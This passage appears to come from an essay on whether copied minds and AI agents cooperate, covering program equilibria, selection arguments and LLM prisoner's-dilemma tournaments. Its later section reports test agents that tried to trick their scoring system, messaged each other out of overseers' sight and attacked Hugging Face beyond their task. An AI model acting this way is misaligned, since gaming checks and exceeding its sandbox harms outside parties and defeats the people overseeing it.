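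Players who can inspect each other can respond to a cheater before being cheated. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all others. If both players submit it, each earns 3, and a player who alone switches to another program earns at most 1. Cooperation is then stable even if they play only once.

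A program that cooperates only with identical programs is fragile, because two such programs that differed by one comma would defect against each other. In 2014 researchers described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other one will cooperate with it. Two of these programs can each find the proof even if different people wrote them. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a simpler method. His program cooperates unconditionally in, say, 5 percent of games. In the rest it runs the other program to see how that program would treat it, and then does the same. Two such programs always cooperate, while a program that always defects earns an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.2, against one of them.

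A client could run an emulated brain, even though nobody could read it line by line. A clan might let clients test a saved copy of its lawyer with staged temptations, as Shulman expected clans to test their own members. The clan could still send a different lawyer from the one the client tested, so the client would need some way to check which mind was running. Such tests would help criminals as much as anyone else, because two gangs planning a robbery could check each other's members for signs of betrayal.

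### Would selection make AIs selfish?

AI models are another kind of copied mind, and a company can already run thousands of copies of one model at once. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection would act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how fast the variants spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies adopt whichever perform best. Hendrycks doubted that the processes that make animals help each other would protect people. AIs aren't related to humans and may eventually gain little from human favours, but they would have many reasons to help other AIs.

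*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which Hendrycks and two colleagues summarise the argument, uses "selfish" unusually broadly, to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to understand. By this definition, an AI that won every contract through honest work could be selfish, because the humans it replaced would lose influence. Hendrycks could therefore be right even if selection favoured lineages that produce, trade and keep their agreements.

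The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles animal domestication more than evolution in the wild. People decide which AIs to copy, and they can choose obedient and unaggressive ones, as breeders did with dogs. Competition between companies doesn't obviously change this, because customers want products that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

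Their reply is strongest where customers can see what they are buying. Customers can easily see whether an AI finishes its work, but not how it behaves when nobody is checking. An obedient AI, like Caplan's docile workers, would also commit fraud if its owner wanted it to.

### Tournaments among language models

Researchers have begun to test these ideas by letting language models play against each other and copying the winners. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes gave each agent 10 units of a resource. Agents took turns giving some of it away, and the recipient got double the amount given. Giving makes the group richer but the giver poorer, so it benefits the giver only if generous agents attract gifts in return. The best-performing half survived each generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Agents running on Claude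 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by those on Gemini 1.5 Flash and then those on GPT-4o.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put small commercial models into the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Most of their seven tournaments began with two copies of each competitor, 24 players in all. After every player had met every other, each competitor's number of copies was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average. A competitor with two copies that scored 20 percent above average would have 2 × 1.2², or 2.88, rounded to three copies in the next phase. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and explained each one.

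The language models nearly always survived, but their styles of play differed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile conditions, where this hurt them badly, and Gemini eliminated the OpenAI agents in one tournament. Anthropic's Claude, which appeared only in the last tournament, was the quickest to resume cooperation after either side had defected, and it still outscored the OpenAI model head-to-head. Matches had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, and at 75 percent, defecting against a reciprocator scores better on average than cooperating. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models took this into account in their explanations and changed their play as a result.

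In other experiments the models write complete strategies instead of choosing each move, which makes it possible to run far more games. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced this method, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt, one of which had the model criticise and rewrite its first draft. Each population began with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and this continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

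Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, over 500 runs each. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. The table shows why aggressive agents usually lost. Aggressive agents would have won a third of the runs if scores had made no difference.

| Model and type of strategy | Aggressive agents' earnings against each other | Cooperative agents' earnings against each other | Runs that aggressive agents won |
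|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, first draft | 1.02 | 3.00 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first draft | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first draft | 1.99 | 3.00 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after self-criticism | 2.43 | 3.00 | 23% |

Aggressive strategies were more successful the better they treated each other, as the theory of extortion would suggest. Claude's strategies also became much less aggressive after it revised them through self-criticism. In the first drafts, its cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, but after revision the gap was only 16 points. Selection in these games seems to favour aggressive strategies that have lost most of their aggression.

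Aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations when Zúñiga Bolívar gave every move a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite. When they also started with eight of the 12 places, they won between 52 and 77 percent of runs, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance. So these cooperative strategies could often resist an aggressive majority, but they were unreliable when a defection might have been a mistake.

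*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation was much weaker in large groups. It simulated 512 users who each told an AI assistant to pursue either its own interests or the group's. Users sometimes copied the model and instructions of someone who was doing better. In one game, players could contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. For each unit contributed, a player got back 0.5 units in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The other games involved preventing a shared disaster and harvesting a shared resource that could run out.

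| Game | Users choosing group-minded instructions: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare achieved: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pot | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best. Small and large groups differ because of how often cooperators end up together. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded users, and its success will attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never have only group-minded users. The players also couldn't retaliate against individuals, because they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Tit-for-tat protects two partners who know each other, but it does little for hundreds of anonymous minds that share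 a power supply or a network. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations would need reputations, ways to communicate or limits on what agents can do. They also note that their agents couldn't change strategy during a game and that real users have other reasons for choosing an assistant.

### Copies that cooperated in an attack

In July 2026, copies of AI models cooperated on a large scale outside any researcher's game, and their cooperation harmed outsiders. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, in environments that should have kept them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,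 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents did it. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), most of the activity came from copies of one internal OpenAI model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they tried to trick the automatic scoring system into passing them. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found this motive in 97, and a wish to help other agents or the group in 21. AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR warns that it may contain errors.

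Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Organisers looked for volunteers whose time had nearly run out, and sometimes pressured them. METR noticed no free riders. This behaviour resembles the loyalty Shulman expected of superorganisms, but the volunteers often gave up little. Several thought the scoring system would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still had a chance abandoned a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work, because the likely benefit was too small to justify the danger to its own score.

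The agents were much less considerate towards Hugging Face. Of 533 agents using the message board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued with the rest of the attack.

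Agents that were copies of the same model still had some trouble working together. They sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to publish cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

The incident is good evidence that copies can help each other while harming outsiders, but weak evidence of what selection would favour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not multiply as a result. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and the agents it studied were the minority that had found the message board, often because they could not solve their tasks honestly.

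### How far language models resemble emulated people

Language models are poor substitutes for emulated people in these experiments, mainly because their character is much easier to change. The same model wrote aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies on request, and the wording of the request changed how well those strategies did. In Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments, the company that made the model was the best predictor of the results, though Google's two models also differed widely. An emulated lawyer would bring decades of habits, friendships and beliefs to each job, and might resign if told to be selfish.

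Models also learn to write like people in general, not to think like one person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether several openly available models reproduce how people cooperate over 100 rounds. The instructions describe each model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and call the two moves blue and yellow, so that the model is less likely to recognise the game. Even a perfect match with the average human player would not show what a particular person's copies would do, and the people whom lenders and employers chose to copy would be far from average.

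The games also leave out most of what copied minds would compete over. Researchers decide which agents multiply, and no agent has to pay for its own computer, so none has to choose between cheating and shutting down, as a worker on a subsistence wage might. Players also can't take away each other's ability to play. A victim of cheating in the prisoner's dilemma loses a few points and can retaliate in the next round, but a clan that seized all of its partner's computers in the first round would leave the partner unable to retaliate.
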